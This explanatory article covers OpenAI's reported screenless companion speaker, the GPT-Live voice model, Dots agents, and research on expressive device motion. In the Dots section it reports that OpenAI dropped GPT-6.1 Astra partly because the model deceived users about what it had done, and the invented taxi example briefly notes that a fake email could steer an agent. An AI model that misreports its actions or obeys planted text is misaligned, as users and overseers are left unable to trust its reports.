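# OpenAI's first consumer hardware product: the planned ChatGPT home companion

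## What was reported in July 2026, and what has OpenAI confirmed?

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has been developing hardware since 2025 with Jony Ive, the former Apple design chief best known for the iPhone. Press reports from 2026 describe their first consumer device as a kind of smart speaker, which, like Amazon's Echo, answers spoken requests and controls other devices. People familiar with the project have told reporters that OpenAI wants the device to feel like a companion. OpenAI has not unveiled the product, named it or described what it does. Most of the reported details come from unnamed sources.

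### Ive, io and LoveFrom

Ive runs LoveFrom, an independent design firm. In *A letter from Sam & Jony*, Ive and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, dated the start of LoveFrom's work with OpenAI to about 2023 (Altman and Ive, 2025). A year into that work, Ive founded a hardware startup, io, with Scott Cannon, Evans Hankey and Tang Tan. The letter, dated 21 May 2025, announced that io would merge with OpenAI, and an update of 9 July 2025 confirmed that the merger was complete. The letter does not name a product, describe a device or give any price. The figure of about $6.5 billion for the purchase comes from news coverage, including *OpenAI's hiring of legendary former Apple design boss Jony Ive* (Kopytoff, Kahn and Oreskovic, 2025).

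Ive did not become an OpenAI employee. LoveFrom stayed independent and took on design work across OpenAI, while the io staff moved onto OpenAI's payroll. Forlini and Herrera (2026), in *Sam Altman and Jony Ive formed a dream team to reinvent hardware*, put LoveFrom's San Francisco staff at 50 to 60 people and OpenAI's hardware group at more than 400. The hardware group works from the old io building in Jackson Square, across town from OpenAI's headquarters. (Apple, which is suing OpenAI over trade secrets, also uses a figure of more than 400, but Apple is counting its former employees across the whole of OpenAI.)

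Tan, who once ran iPhone product design, is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer. Hankey, a former head of industrial design at Apple, leads development of the speaker, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker*. In June 2026, OpenAI hired Paul Meade, who had led work on Apple's Vision Pro headset.

In February 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI employees had complained that LoveFrom was secretive and slow to revise designs. According to MacRumors' summary of that report, *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera*, Ive reportedly makes the final call on almost every design choice.

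### The July report

On 14 July 2026, Mark Gurman of Bloomberg reported that the device would be a portable smart speaker without a screen. He attributed this to unnamed people familiar with the matter. Slashdot's *OpenAI's First Device Will Be Moveable, Screenless Speaker Built as AI Companion* reproduced long passages of the article.

According to Gurman's sources, the device would control smart-home appliances, play media, answer questions and respond to messages, much like an ordinary smart speaker. Other features are less common. A rechargeable battery would let its owner carry it from room to room. It would have a camera and other sensors, and it would learn about its owner from personal information such as emails. It would also be proactive, offering information or acting before anyone asks. Mechanical parts would move on their own to make the machine seem alive. For conversation,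 it would use a more advanced version of GPT-Live, the ChatGPT voice mode that OpenAI had released that month and that can listen and speak at the same time.

The companion description also comes from this article, in which Gurman wrote that the goal is "for the device to feel like a companion" and to become a physical manifestation of ChatGPT. He also reported that OpenAI staff do not think of the product as a speaker. Internally, they describe it as a first-of-its-kind computer built for AI that should make busy people more productive. The article attributes both ideas to OpenAI, although a companion and a productivity computer are rather different products.

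Outlets that retold the story the same day chose different descriptions of the device. The best-known version of the companion description is Mirchandani's Digital Trends headline, *OpenAI's first hardware product sounds more like a companion than a speaker* (2026). *OpenAI's first device sounds more like an Alexa beater* (Wallace, 2026) compared the device with Amazon's voice assistant, while iPhone in Canada's *OpenAI's First Product Is Reportedly a Screenless AI Companion, Not a Phone* (2026) contrasted it with the smartphone. All three articles rely on Gurman's reporting, so they show how widely it spread but do not independently confirm it.

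The word "companion" was already in use before July 2026. A year earlier, AI Magazine (2025) wrote that Altman had reportedly given OpenAI staff a target of shipping 100 million AI "companions". That account is also second-hand, but it makes it less likely that a journalist came up with the term to describe a talking speaker. It does not establish that Altman meant an AI system designed or used for a continuing, personal relationship with its user, beyond carrying out tasks.

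An OpenAI spokesperson declined to comment on the speaker, according to The Next Web. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants its speaker to feel alive* that the company did not immediately reply to a request for comment, and BGR's *OpenAI's First Device Might Have Been Revealed* noted that OpenAI had not officially announced the product. Gurman wrote that the plans could still change as development and the legal process continued, a caveat that several retellings left out of their headlines.

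### In what sense it is the "first" device

The speaker would not be the first hardware OpenAI has sold. One day after Gurman's report, customers began to receive Codex Micro, a small keypad for programmers who use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI made it with Work Louder, a boutique keyboard manufacturer, and TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026) gave its price as $230. The Next Web classed the keypad as a developer accessory and the speaker as the first consumer product from io.

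In February 2026, OpenAI told a court that its first hardware device would not ship for at least another year, but it shipped a keypad in July. The court statement is consistent with that release only if OpenAI meant the first device from the io team, which was the subject of the court case. The home companion is a "first device" in that same sense.

### What OpenAI has said on the record

The earliest specific statements about the product came from a lawsuit. In 2025, the audio startup iyO sued OpenAI and io over the similarity of their names. That June, Tan had to describe the product to the court to distinguish it from iyO's earpieces. Tan declared that its design was not final, "but it is not an in-ear device, nor a wearable device" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Tan also said it was at least a year away from announcement or sale, according to 9to5Mac, which cited Altman's earlier description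 of something that "fits in your pocket or sits on your desk".

Tan's statement referred only to the prototype that Altman had mentioned in the video announcing the io deal. It does not rule out a later wearable, although BGR's *Io's Mysterious ChatGPT Device Won't Be A Wearable* treated it as confirmation that OpenAI would not make a wearable io device. It also does not prove that the 2025 prototype is the speaker described in 2026.

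In November 2025 Altman and Ive spoke about the project on stage. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Teases Pocket-Sized, 'Screenless' AI Device Co-Designed with Jony Ive, Launches Prototype* reported that they had a prototype and thought it could reach the market in about two years. They mostly described the mood they wanted the device to create, which Altman compared to sitting in a cabin by a lake. He also made a more substantial remark, quoted by Forlini and Herrera, that the device would have "incredible contextual awareness of your whole life". No named OpenAI executive has come closer to the account Gurman's sources later gave, in which the speaker studies its owner. In that remark, Altman did not say which sensors or records would supply this awareness.

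Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, gave the first timetable in an interview at Davos on 19 January 2026, reported in Axios' *OpenAI aims to debut first device in 2026* (2026). He said the company was "on track" to unveil a device in the second half of the year, but called that schedule only the "most likely" one. He did not commit to sales in 2026 and would not say whether the device was a pin, an earpiece or something else.

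Three weeks later, OpenAI gave a firmer date in the iyO case, stating in a filing of 9 February 2026 that the device "will not ship to customers before the end of February 2027", as quoted by Complex. Peter Welinder, an OpenAI vice president, added that the company had not yet created packaging or marketing materials. He also said that OpenAI had decided against using the name "io", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's first AI device won't arrive until 2027*. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Drops 'io' Branding for Planned AI Hardware* reported that a new name would follow. The US District Court for the Northern District of California later granted iyO a preliminary injunction, which restrains a party while a lawsuit is undecided (*Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, 2026).

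Both The Decoder and TechRepublic presented the February date as later than OpenAI had previously indicated. They seem to confuse showing the device with shipping it. Lehane had spoken of showing it, and io had promised in a May 2025 promotional video to share the team's work "next year". OpenAI could unveil the device in late 2026 and first ship it in 2027 without any delay.

OpenAI made its last relevant statement on the record in early August 2026, when it asked a judge to dismiss Apple's lawsuit. The Next Web's *OpenAI's first gadget is a $300 doughnut-shaped speaker that moves* quotes the company as writing, "OpenAI is building something entirely new and different from anything at Apple." The statement contains no product detail, and OpenAI has an obvious reason to say this as the defendant in a trade-secret case.

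### What rests on unnamed sources

On 20 February 2026, five months before Bloomberg's July article, The Information reported that OpenAI's first device would be a smart speaker with a camera, likely priced at $200 to $300, and that it would ship in February 2027 at the earliest. According to Reuters' *OpenAI developing AI devices including smart speaker, The Information reports* (2026), the price came from two people with knowledge of the speaker, and one person familiar with the plans said that more than 200 people were working on a family of devices. MacRumors' summary also lists face recognition similar to Apple's Face ID and the ability to make purchases. It describes an internal presentation in which OpenAI employees heard that the speaker would observe its users and suggest actions, such as going to bed early before a morning meeting.

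In a further Bloomberg report on 6 August 2026, Gurman's sources described a doughnut-shaped device about the size of a hockey puck, made of a premium metal and priced at $300 to $400. MacRumors' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Speaker Will Be Hockey Puck-Sized and Cost Over $300* (2026) added that moving components would help to show when the speaker is responding, and that lights would show when it is listening. Notebookcheck gave the diameter as about 7.6 centimetres and said the central hole would make the device easier to grip with one hand. A standard ice hockey puck is 7.6 centimetres wide, so the figure may come from the puck comparison and not from a measurement of the device.

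Gurman's most recent report came on 6 December 2026. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI首款AI硬件曝光* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI would release the device in 2027 and that it would centre on Dots, OpenAI's personal AI agents with cartoon-like characters. MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches Always-On 'Dots' Agents to Rival Meta's Muse* (2026) dates the launch of Dots to 29 September 2026.

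The table sets these statements side by side.

| Date | Who | What they said | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2025 | Altman and Ive | io will merge with OpenAI; no product or price | On the record: Altman and Ive |
| June 2025 | Tang Tan | Prototype is neither in-ear nor wearable; design not final; at least a year from announcement or sale | On the record: court declaration |
| November 2025 | Altman and Ive | A prototype exists; about two years to market | On the record: stage interview |
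| 19 January 2026 | Chris Lehane | Unveiling "on track" for the second half of 2026; no commitment on sales | On the record: interview with Axios |
| 9 February 2026 | OpenAI | No shipment before the end of February 2027; no packaging yet | On the record: court filing |
| 20 February 2026 | The Information | Smart speaker with camera and face recognition; $200 to $300; February 2027 at the earliest | Unnamed sources, two of them for the price |
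| 14 July 2026 | Bloomberg | Portable, screenless, with camera and moving parts; meant to feel like a companion; unveiling in 2026, release in 2027 | Unnamed sources |
| Early August 2026 | OpenAI | Product is "entirely new and different from anything at Apple" | On the record: court filing |
| 6 August 2026 | Bloomberg | Doughnut shape, hockey-puck size, metal; $300 to $400; release in 2027 | Unnamed sources |
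| 6 December 2026 | Mark Gurman | Built around Dots; release in 2027 | No named source |

### Which details have held and which have changed

The core of the description has been stable since February 2026. The Information and Bloomberg separately reported a speaker with a camera that learns about its user and makes suggestions unprompted. Their agreement is stronger evidence than the dozens of retellings, although outsiders can't tell whether they had different sources. The speaker also fits Tan's declaration, but not a January 2026 rumour, relayed by PhoneArena, that the first device would be a pair of earbuds code-named "Sweet Pea". TechSpot wrote that court filings "later" excluded an in-ear device, but Tan made that declaration about seven months before the rumour. The earbuds may have been a separate project or a mistake.

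The reported price range rose from $200 to $300 in February to $300 to $400 in August. MacRumors' *OpenAI's First Devices* still gave the lower range at the end of July. These reports don't establish that OpenAI raised its price by $100, because the two ranges come from different newsrooms and The Next Web wrote in August that OpenAI had "discussed" $300 to $400. No one at OpenAI has publicly named a price.

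The expected release year of 2027 has stayed consistent, but there is less support for "early 2027". OpenAI promised the court only that it would not ship before a certain date. By late July, MacRumors expected the speaker in early 2027, treating the earliest possible date as a forecast. Gurman's reports give only the year. A release in autumn 2027 would not contradict anything OpenAI has said, and it would match the two-year timeline Altman and Ive mentioned in November 2025.

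Face recognition had dropped out of the reported components by August, when neither The Next Web nor Android Authority's *OpenAI's first AI smart speaker reportedly won't just talk, it'll move too* (2026) listed it. OpenAI may have abandoned the feature, or Bloomberg's sources may not have discussed it. The July and August coverage could not have named Dots, because OpenAI had not yet launched them, so their arrival in December looks more like an addition than a change of plan.

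Reports also differ on how settled the design is. A source told Forlini and Herrera in July that the first device's design was final, a week after Gurman had warned that plans could change. Both may be right if the casing is fixed but the software and schedule are not. Punto Informatico's *Il dispositivo OpenAI con i ChatGPT dot, come Meta Muse Charm* suggested in December that a screen could not be ruled out, but it offered no source, and every detailed report since July has described a device without one. The pictures in such articles are no guide to the design. Punto Informatico called its image pure fantasy, and Android Authority labelled its own as a concept made with AI.

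Some claims from unnamed sources deserve more caution than others. Gurman's August sources said the device looks and acts "nothing like an Apple product", in the same week that OpenAI made the same argument to a judge, so they may well have been speaking in the company's interest. The reports about the device's shape, size and battery are less likely to be slanted in this way, since these details do little for OpenAI's defence and anyone will be able to check them once the product is on sale.

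That had not happened by the second week of December 2026. Punto Informatico on 7 December and IT之家 on 8 December still described the device as a future product. OpenAI then had about three weeks left to meet the timetable Lehane gave in January.

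## How would the device see, listen, speak and act?

OpenAI has published nothing about what is inside the speaker, but it has published a good deal about GPT-Live and Dots, the software that press reports connect with the device. ChatGPT customers already use both. Any account of how the software and hardware would work together is largely inference.

### The reported parts

Smart speakers usually have several microphones, so that software can compare the sound arriving at each one and favour sound from the direction of the person talking. The number of microphones in OpenAI's device is unknown.

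The camera would help the device learn who was using it and what was around them, according to MacRumors' account of a February report by The Information. CE Pro's *OpenAI Reportedly Developing Screen-Free AI Companion for Smart Home* (2026) also lists "environmental sensors" with a similar purpose, which could mean anything from a thermometer to a motion detector.

OpenAI's current voice model could not use a camera directly. It launched in July without support for video, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), and OpenAI's developer page *GPT-Live 1* lists only audio and text as inputs. OpenAI said at launch that it was working on video, and the more advanced version of GPT-Live that Gurman's sources described may include it. Otherwise, a second model would have to describe the images in text for the voice model. This would be enough to convey that someone is holding a suitcase,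 but it would take longer and lose whatever the second model left out.

The lack of a screen is a bigger drawback than it would have been a few years ago. ChatGPT Voice now shows cards with weather, share prices and sports results while it talks, and Dots return finished work for their owner to review. A screenless speaker would have to read all this aloud or send it to a phone. Listening works well enough for a weather forecast, but few people would want to hear six flight options read out.

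The lights that reportedly show when the speaker is listening would presumably stay on throughout a conversation, because GPT-Live listens even while it talks. It is less clear what they would show when the camera is on but nobody is talking to the device. Forlini and Herrera describe the moving parts in human terms, as does Moon's (2026) headline, *OpenAI's first device will reportedly be a 'humanlike' rechargeable speaker*, although a doughnut-shaped object has no obvious face or limbs.

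In Gurman's report, the owner carries the speaker and only parts of it move by themselves. The combination of a battery and moving parts has led to a common misreading that the whole device travels on its own. Techopedia's *OpenAI’s Portable AI Speaker Could Change the Smart Home* opens by calling it a companion that "follows you around your house". CE Pro's phrase "intended to move from room to room" can be read the same way, as perhaps can The Next Web's "parts that move on their own". Because the speaker has to be carried, it could see and hear only the room where someone last left it, and perhaps hear the next one.

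### From a chain of models to one that listens while it speaks

A conversation with an ordinary smart speaker begins with a wake word, such as "Alexa". A small program on the device listens for that word and, after detecting it, starts sending sound to the company's servers. Several models then work in sequence. In the original ChatGPT Voice, as OpenAI describes it, a speech-to-text model transcribed the user's speech, a large language model wrote a reply, and a text-to-speech model read it aloud. The three models' delays added up, and transcription discarded tone and pacing, so "I'm fine" looked the same whether the user was cheerful or close to tears.

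The chain had to detect when the user had finished speaking. Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that OpenAI's earlier systems used a turn detector, a tiny model that predicted when the much larger language model should start. If a detector waited for half a second of silence, it would interrupt anyone who paused for longer to remember a name. Waiting for a second and a half would reduce interruptions but delay every reply by at least that long.

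ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, the second generation, replaced the three models with one that took in and produced audio directly. It answered faster and could pick up tone, but it still took turns, and background noise or a short pause could trigger a reply at the wrong moment.

GPT-Live's voice model is full-duplex. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* explains that the term comes from telecommunications, where it describes a line that carries signals in both directions at once. The model processes sound as a continuous stream of short pieces while it produces speech. Many times a second, it chooses whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool. It makes these choices without a turn detector in the audio path, and silence is only one of the cues it can use. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) says that the models can follow pauses, interruptions and changes of pace.

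The difference is clearest when a user interrupts. If a cook asks for a pasta recipe and calls out halfway through the answer that there are no eggs, a chained system has to detect the new speech, stop its reply, wait for the cook to finish, transcribe the remark and begin again. GPT-Live processes the remark while it is still talking and can change its answer mid-sentence. It can also say "mhmm" while the cook thinks aloud, or stay silent if asked.

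Listening while speaking is harder with a loudspeaker than with headphones because the microphones pick up the device's own voice from a few centimetres away. Software has to subtract that sound before it can tell whether anyone in the room has started to speak. A turn-based assistant can partly avoid the problem by relying less on its microphones while it talks, but a full-duplex assistant has to solve it because it listens and talks at the same time.

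OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports that GPT-Live-1 scored 30 percentage points higher than the company's GPT-Realtime-2.1 model on Full Duplex Bench, a test of pauses, turn-taking, interruptions and short acknowledgements. Speak, a language-learning company, found that its learners were interrupted almost 80% less often by GPT-Live-1 than by earlier turn-based systems. Language learners often pause to search for words, and turn detectors fail at such pauses, so the gain would probably be smaller for someone who only wants to turn off the lights. OpenAI also had people compare GPT-Live with Advanced Voice Mode in conversations of five to ten minutes. They strongly preferred GPT-Live, but the launch post does not give the margin.

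A home is a harder setting than a one-to-one call. Another OpenAI test covers background speech and remarks meant for somebody else, which are both common in a family kitchen. The system that Uberti and Malkani describe also sorts overlapping audio into user and assistant messages, because ChatGPT's chat display and parts of its safety software still need separate turns. They describe only one user and do not explain how the system would tell two members of a household apart.

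GPT-Live uses two models to keep conversation fast. A voice model talks with the user and passes questions that need a web search or longer reasoning to a larger model, which was GPT-5.5 at launch. To save time, the server prepares the larger model with the conversation so far as soon as the session opens. The voice model can fill a short wait by talking, but Uberti and Malkani admit that it cannot hide an arbitrarily slow response. In October, OpenAI gave the voice model a wider range of short phrases for telling users that it is searching, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

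Both models run on OpenAI's servers. If the speaker uses the same arrangement, it will need a good internet connection for every conversation, and how quickly it replies will depend on the distance to the server as well as on the model. OpenAI secretly ran GPT-Live alongside Advanced Voice Mode on a share of real voice sessions, without letting users hear the new model, and found that sending a session to a distant data centre added delay at several points. The engineers also cut the number of network round trips needed to start the audio from six to one. At 50 milliseconds per round trip, an assumed but ordinary figure, the wait would fall from 300 milliseconds to 50. They aim for replies in under a second, as people expect from one another.

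Starting quickly would matter a lot on a home device, because it is unlikely to keep a GPT-Live session open all day. OpenAI charges developers $0.05 a minute for the voice model, or $72 a day, before any charge for the larger model. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, but constantly streaming from a silent living room to a data centre would still be wasteful and would drain the battery. A less demanding trigger on the device itself, such as a wake word, a touch or a motion sensor, would probably have to open the session. OpenAI has not said which it would use.

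### What Dots can reach and when they must ask

GPT-Live handles the conversation, and Dots could carry out many of the actions. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes them as "always-on agents" that can keep working after their owner closes the chat. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) explains that each Dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Dots run on GPT-6 Astra. Owners can reach their Dot through ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams, and the Japanese version of the launch page, OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), also mentions text messages and voice calls. A speaker would be another way to reach the Dot, which would still run in the cloud.

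The apps include email and calendars. Since late October, ChatGPT users have been able to connect iCloud Mail and Calendar, search their messages and change their appointments. Voice conversations have worked with connected apps since September, so people can already do some of this by speaking to a phone. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* also lists travel arrangements among the tasks.

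In an early trial, the technology journalist Casey Newton used a Dot called Kicker, which looked like a pillowy blue cloud. According to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), Kicker turned down a radio interview that clashed with Newton's schedule and drafted an email to a lawyer. It also helped with an insurance form by finding the lease, searching city websites and checking budget documents. Newton was impressed after limited testing. These are office tasks, and Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots Dichotomy*, found the combination of cuddly faces and serious work confusing.

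On 2 December, OpenAI extended Dots to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide. The examples in its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* include household bills and flat-hunting. In another example, a Dot notices that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. It checks the shop's price-match policy without needing fresh approval, but because a refund request affects money and another company, it starts one only after the owner approves.

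Owners choose which apps to connect and can define, to some extent, what a Dot may do on its own. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists Custom Rules, in which owners set their preferences, and a separate check before a Dot acts. Keverenge reported that a Dot asks before taking sensitive actions. On a phone, the owner can read what they are agreeing to, but it is unclear how a screenless speaker would ask for approval or whether a spoken "yes" would be enough for a purchase.

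OpenAI also calls Dots proactive, and two features already in ChatGPT show how this can work. An automation can start when something changes in a connected app, such as when new information arrives in a channel the user has asked ChatGPT to follow. Since 28 October, some American customers have also received text messages from their Dots with updates that may be relevant to them. Spoken updates would be more intrusive than texts, which people can leave until later, because a voice interrupts everyone in the room.

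The device would need memory on two timescales. Within a conversation, the voice model works from a running record of what both sides have said. When that record grows too long, the system condenses it, presumably with some risk of losing details, then loads the shorter version into a second copy of the model and switches over while the first copy is still talking. For longer-term memory, OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources, depending on the plan and region, and notes that memory does not keep every detail. A Dot that someone texts has the same memory as that person's Dot in the app, which suggests that a speaker could share it too. That would be convenient for someone living alone, but in a family the speaker might answer a child from a parent's memory.

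The reliability of the underlying model matters more once the device can act. In one evaluation, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but an owner cannot tell from a relative figure how many mistakes to expect in a month. The day before the launch of Dots, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. Altman and other executives then assured customers that Dots would run on GPT-6 Astra.

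The role of Dots in the speaker is still poorly documented. IT之家 attributed the idea of a device based on them to Gurman, but Punto Informatico called it a hypothesis and credited Gurman only with the shape and size. If the idea is right, OpenAI would have to portray a fuzzy cartoon character without a screen, presumably through the device's voice, lights and movement.

### An invented example: the packed bag

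Suppose Ana has ordered a taxi for 16:00 to catch an 18:40 flight. At 15:05 the airline emails her that the flight will now leave at 20:40, but she doesn't see the message because she is packing in the living room, where the speaker stands on a shelf. This example illustrates how the device's parts could work together, but no report describes the device doing this.

First, if Ana has connected her inbox, the email's arrival could trigger her Dot, which would compare the email with the flight in her calendar and the taxi company's confirmation. This would probably happen on OpenAI's servers, without involving the speaker. The Dot might misread a time zone, or the itinerary might belong to a colleague who had sent Ana a copy. The email could also be a fake written to make the Dot do something harmful.

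Next, the camera picks up Ana and her suitcase. A simple motion detector on the device could determine when an image is worth examining, and a larger model on a server would then probably identify what is in it. The data would be images of the room and perhaps of Ana's face, if the product keeps the face recognition reported in February. The model could mistake a gym bag for luggage or Ana's sister for Ana. If Ana had left the speaker in the kitchen, its camera would not capture her or the suitcase.

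The Dot can work out from the email and the calendar alone that the taxi will come two hours too early. The camera adds only that Ana is at home and getting ready, so she may not have heard about the delay. A large model in the cloud would have to connect these facts, using stored information about Ana's habits. It could easily draw the wrong conclusion, since she may be packing for a different trip or may have read the email on her watch.

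Small errors also build up along such a chain. To take an invented example, if reading the email, recognising the scene, linking the two and changing the taxi each succeeded 95% of the time, and the failures were independent, the whole sequence would succeed about 81% of the time. A device that handles each step well could therefore still fail in about one of every five attempts.

The system now has to decide whether to speak. One simple rule is to speak when *p* × *B* is greater than *D*, where *p* is the probability that the news is both correct and new to Ana, *B* is the benefit to her if it is, and *D* is the disruption of interrupting her. If *p* is 0.7 and an interruption is as annoying as losing five minutes, news that saves Ana from wasting 120 minutes by taking a taxi too early has an expected benefit of 84 minutes, so the device should speak. News of a discount worth three minutes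 of her time has an expected benefit of 2.1 minutes, so the device should stay quiet.

The calculation is easy, but its inputs are hard to estimate. *C* goes up if Ana is on the phone, if a baby is asleep or if a guest should not learn that the house will be empty. The microphones and camera could supply some of that information, and a model on the server would probably assess it, perhaps after the device quickly checks for voices in the room. The Dot could send a text instead, which lowers *C*, but Ana may not read it until the taxi is outside. OpenAI says that Dots learn from feedback, so someone who doesn't complain about unwanted interruptions might get more of them.

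If the device speaks, it opens a voice session, and GPT-Live tells Ana the new departure time and offers to move the taxi to 18:00. Ana's voice, the sound of the room and the details of the trip pass through OpenAI's servers. If she interrupts to say that her sister is driving her instead, a turn-based system could mistake the sound of a zip for the end of her sentence. GPT-Live is more likely to let her finish, but it might still take a "yes" from the television or another family member as Ana's approval.

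If Ana agrees, the Dot would use its cloud browser or a connected app to change the booking. It would need her taxi account, her address and possibly her payment details, and the taxi company's computers would process the change. The Dot should secure the new taxi before cancelling the old one, or Ana could be left with neither. It should also check the flight with the airline again, because airlines sometimes shorten a delay after announcing it, and a taxi two hours late is a much more serious mistake than one two hours early.

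Finally, the speaker says that it has moved the taxi. Ana has little reason to doubt it, but GPT-6.1 Astra regularly got such statements wrong. A message from the taxi company would confirm the change, but she would have to pick up her phone to read it.

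## Why would moving parts make a speaker feel like a companion?

Nothing in Ana's example required the speaker to move. According to Bloomberg's sources, as quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, the mechanical parts are there to give users "a sense that it is alive". Psychologists have good evidence that movement can create this impression, but there is much less evidence that it lasts, or that people want it from a device that also does practical tasks such as booking taxis.

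### Seeing intentions in motion

The classic demonstration is a silent film, about two and a half minutes long, in which two triangles and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed it to 34 undergraduate women and asked them to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living beings, mostly people but in two cases birds. Nineteen told a connected story, commonly about two men fighting over a woman. The one woman who described the film in geometric terms also called the large triangle "he" by the end.

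Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 women to treat the shapes as people, and 35 of them described the large triangle as aggressive or something similar. The researchers attributed this to the large triangle striking the small one more often than the reverse, and to the small one ending up motionless against a wall. When a third group watched the film backwards, their stories varied far more. People easily see a moving shape as alive, but they agree on what it is doing only if the movements fit together.

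Heider and Simmel built a story into their film, since their own list of scenes has shapes that "fight" and "chase". Other animations produce the effect too. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* tested 32 new animations with 66 people, and *When shapes are more than shapes* notes that clips of 13 to 23 seconds were enough to convey stories other than fights. A speaker on a shelf cannot chase or run away as a cartoon triangle can, but it could turn or tilt a part towards someone who speaks.

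People also respond socially to voices, even from devices with no moving parts, such as the Amazon Echo. *Speed Dating with Voice User Interfaces* (Ostrowski, Fu and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research which found that some Echo owners used personal pronouns for "Alexa", and that those owners tended to be more satisfied. OpenAI's device would reportedly combine movement with a conversational voice, memory of its user and a tendency to speak first. Most experiments change several of these at once, so it is hard to tell how much movement contributes.

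### Apple's expressive lamp

Apple researchers have come closest to testing movement by itself. Hu, Sivapurapu and colleagues (2025), in *ELEGNT*, built a desk lamp on a robotic arm with six joints, taking their inspiration from the lamps in Pixar's short film *Luxo Jr.* They treat each movement as having two kinds of value. Its functional value, *F*, comes from reaching a goal, such as lighting a book. Its expressive value, *E*, comes from conveying an intention, attention, an attitude or an emotion along the way. The lamp should choose the movement with the highest total of

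*F* + *γE*,

where *γ* sets how much expression counts. At *γ* = 0 only the goal matters. The formula is a way of thinking about design more than a working program, because animators and researchers shaped the movements in the experiment by hand.

In one scene the lamp reminds a person to drink water. The functional version points at the cup, lights up and speaks. The expressive version also pushes the cup towards the person and turns its head to them before speaking. Hu and colleagues recruited 30 people inside Apple and kept the responses of the 21 who completed the survey and spent at least ten minutes on it. Each participant watched videos of both versions doing six tasks and rated the lamp from 0 to 100 on six qualities, including human-likeness and sense of connection.

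The expressive lamp averaged 56.16 and the functional one 28.77. The difference was clearest in whether the lamp seemed to have a character and weakest in how intelligent it seemed. The expressive version scored higher on every measure when the lamp played music, chatted or gave the water reminder. When it lit a photograph, projected instructions or reported a failure, the two versions did not differ significantly in engagement, perceived intelligence or willingness to interact. OpenAI staff reportedly see the company's product as a productivity computer, and setting timers and changing appointments are closer to this second group of tasks, so expressive movement may add less there.

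The very small p-value (below 0.0001) makes the result look more certain than it is. The reported test statistic is about what one would get by treating all 756 ratings of each version as independent, although they came from only 21 people. None of these people were in the same room as the lamp. In the music and conversation scenes, the functional lamp did not move, so those ratings compare a moving lamp with a still one, which is arguably the more useful comparison for a smart speaker.

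### Separating the four cues

Ostrowski and colleagues brought 34 families, 92 people aged 4 to 69, into a laboratory to try three devices each. One was always Jibo, a tabletop robot that turns towards people who greet it and shifts its posture as it talks. The others were Amazon or Google devices. In all three rounds of the study, participants rated Jibo as more of a companion than the other devices, and as more trustworthy and competent. They also rated it higher for "always learning about me", apparently because of its manner, since no device had much time to learn anything in a single session.

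Jibo also had its own voice, name and scripted personality, so its effect cannot be credited to movement alone. The third round included a better test of movement. The researchers fitted a rotating flag to an Amazon Echo Spot and compared it with an Echo Show, which had no flag. They counted smiles, laughter, compliments and other responses, and recorded an average of 28.79 around Jibo, 12.22 around the Echo with the flag and 11.21 around the one without. The two Echos did not differ significantly. Families rated the Echo with the flag as more of a companion, but they called it "Alexa" and the other one "Computer", which may explain the higher rating.

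The flag turned mechanically, while Jibo turned to people. If the parts of OpenAI's speaker merely spin or pulse, the flag is probably the better guide to their effect. (Cynthia Breazeal, the study's senior author, helped to develop Jibo, according to the MIT Media Lab, although the flag result does nothing to promote the robot.)

A body does not make up for a worse voice. *Botson* (2026) compared a small robot with a voice-only assistant, both using OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Participants rated the voice-only assistant 4.33 for helpfulness on average and the robot 2.83, but had no overall preference about which to trust for correct answers. They said conversation flowed better with the voice-only assistant, partly because it sounded more natural. With GPT-Live, OpenAI's device should not have the robot's disadvantage in voice quality.

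Speaking first is the riskiest of the four cues. Many people who watched Apple's lamp were less comfortable with it when it started an interaction. "I don't like my life to be controlled by a robot," one wrote about its reminder to drink water. Another said playfulness made the same reminder welcome when it might otherwise have been annoying. Movement may therefore help a proactive assistant mainly by making its interruptions less annoying.

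### What a body in the room adds

Other researchers have compared robots with animated characters or with video of the same robot. *Appearance* (2021) summarises an analysis of 65 such studies, of which 78.5% found that a physical body improved people's perceptions of the agent or their performance of a task. Another 15.4% found no change, and 6.1% found that something got worse. This count is generous, because a study needed to find an improvement in only one of the two. The robots also vary greatly in design, as *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (2019) points out, which makes it hard to say what kind of body helps.

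In the most thorough of these comparisons, Kiesler and colleagues (2008) tested how people responded to a robot in the room, a life-size video projection of it, a life-size animated version and the same animation on a computer screen. Responses generally became less favourable in that order.

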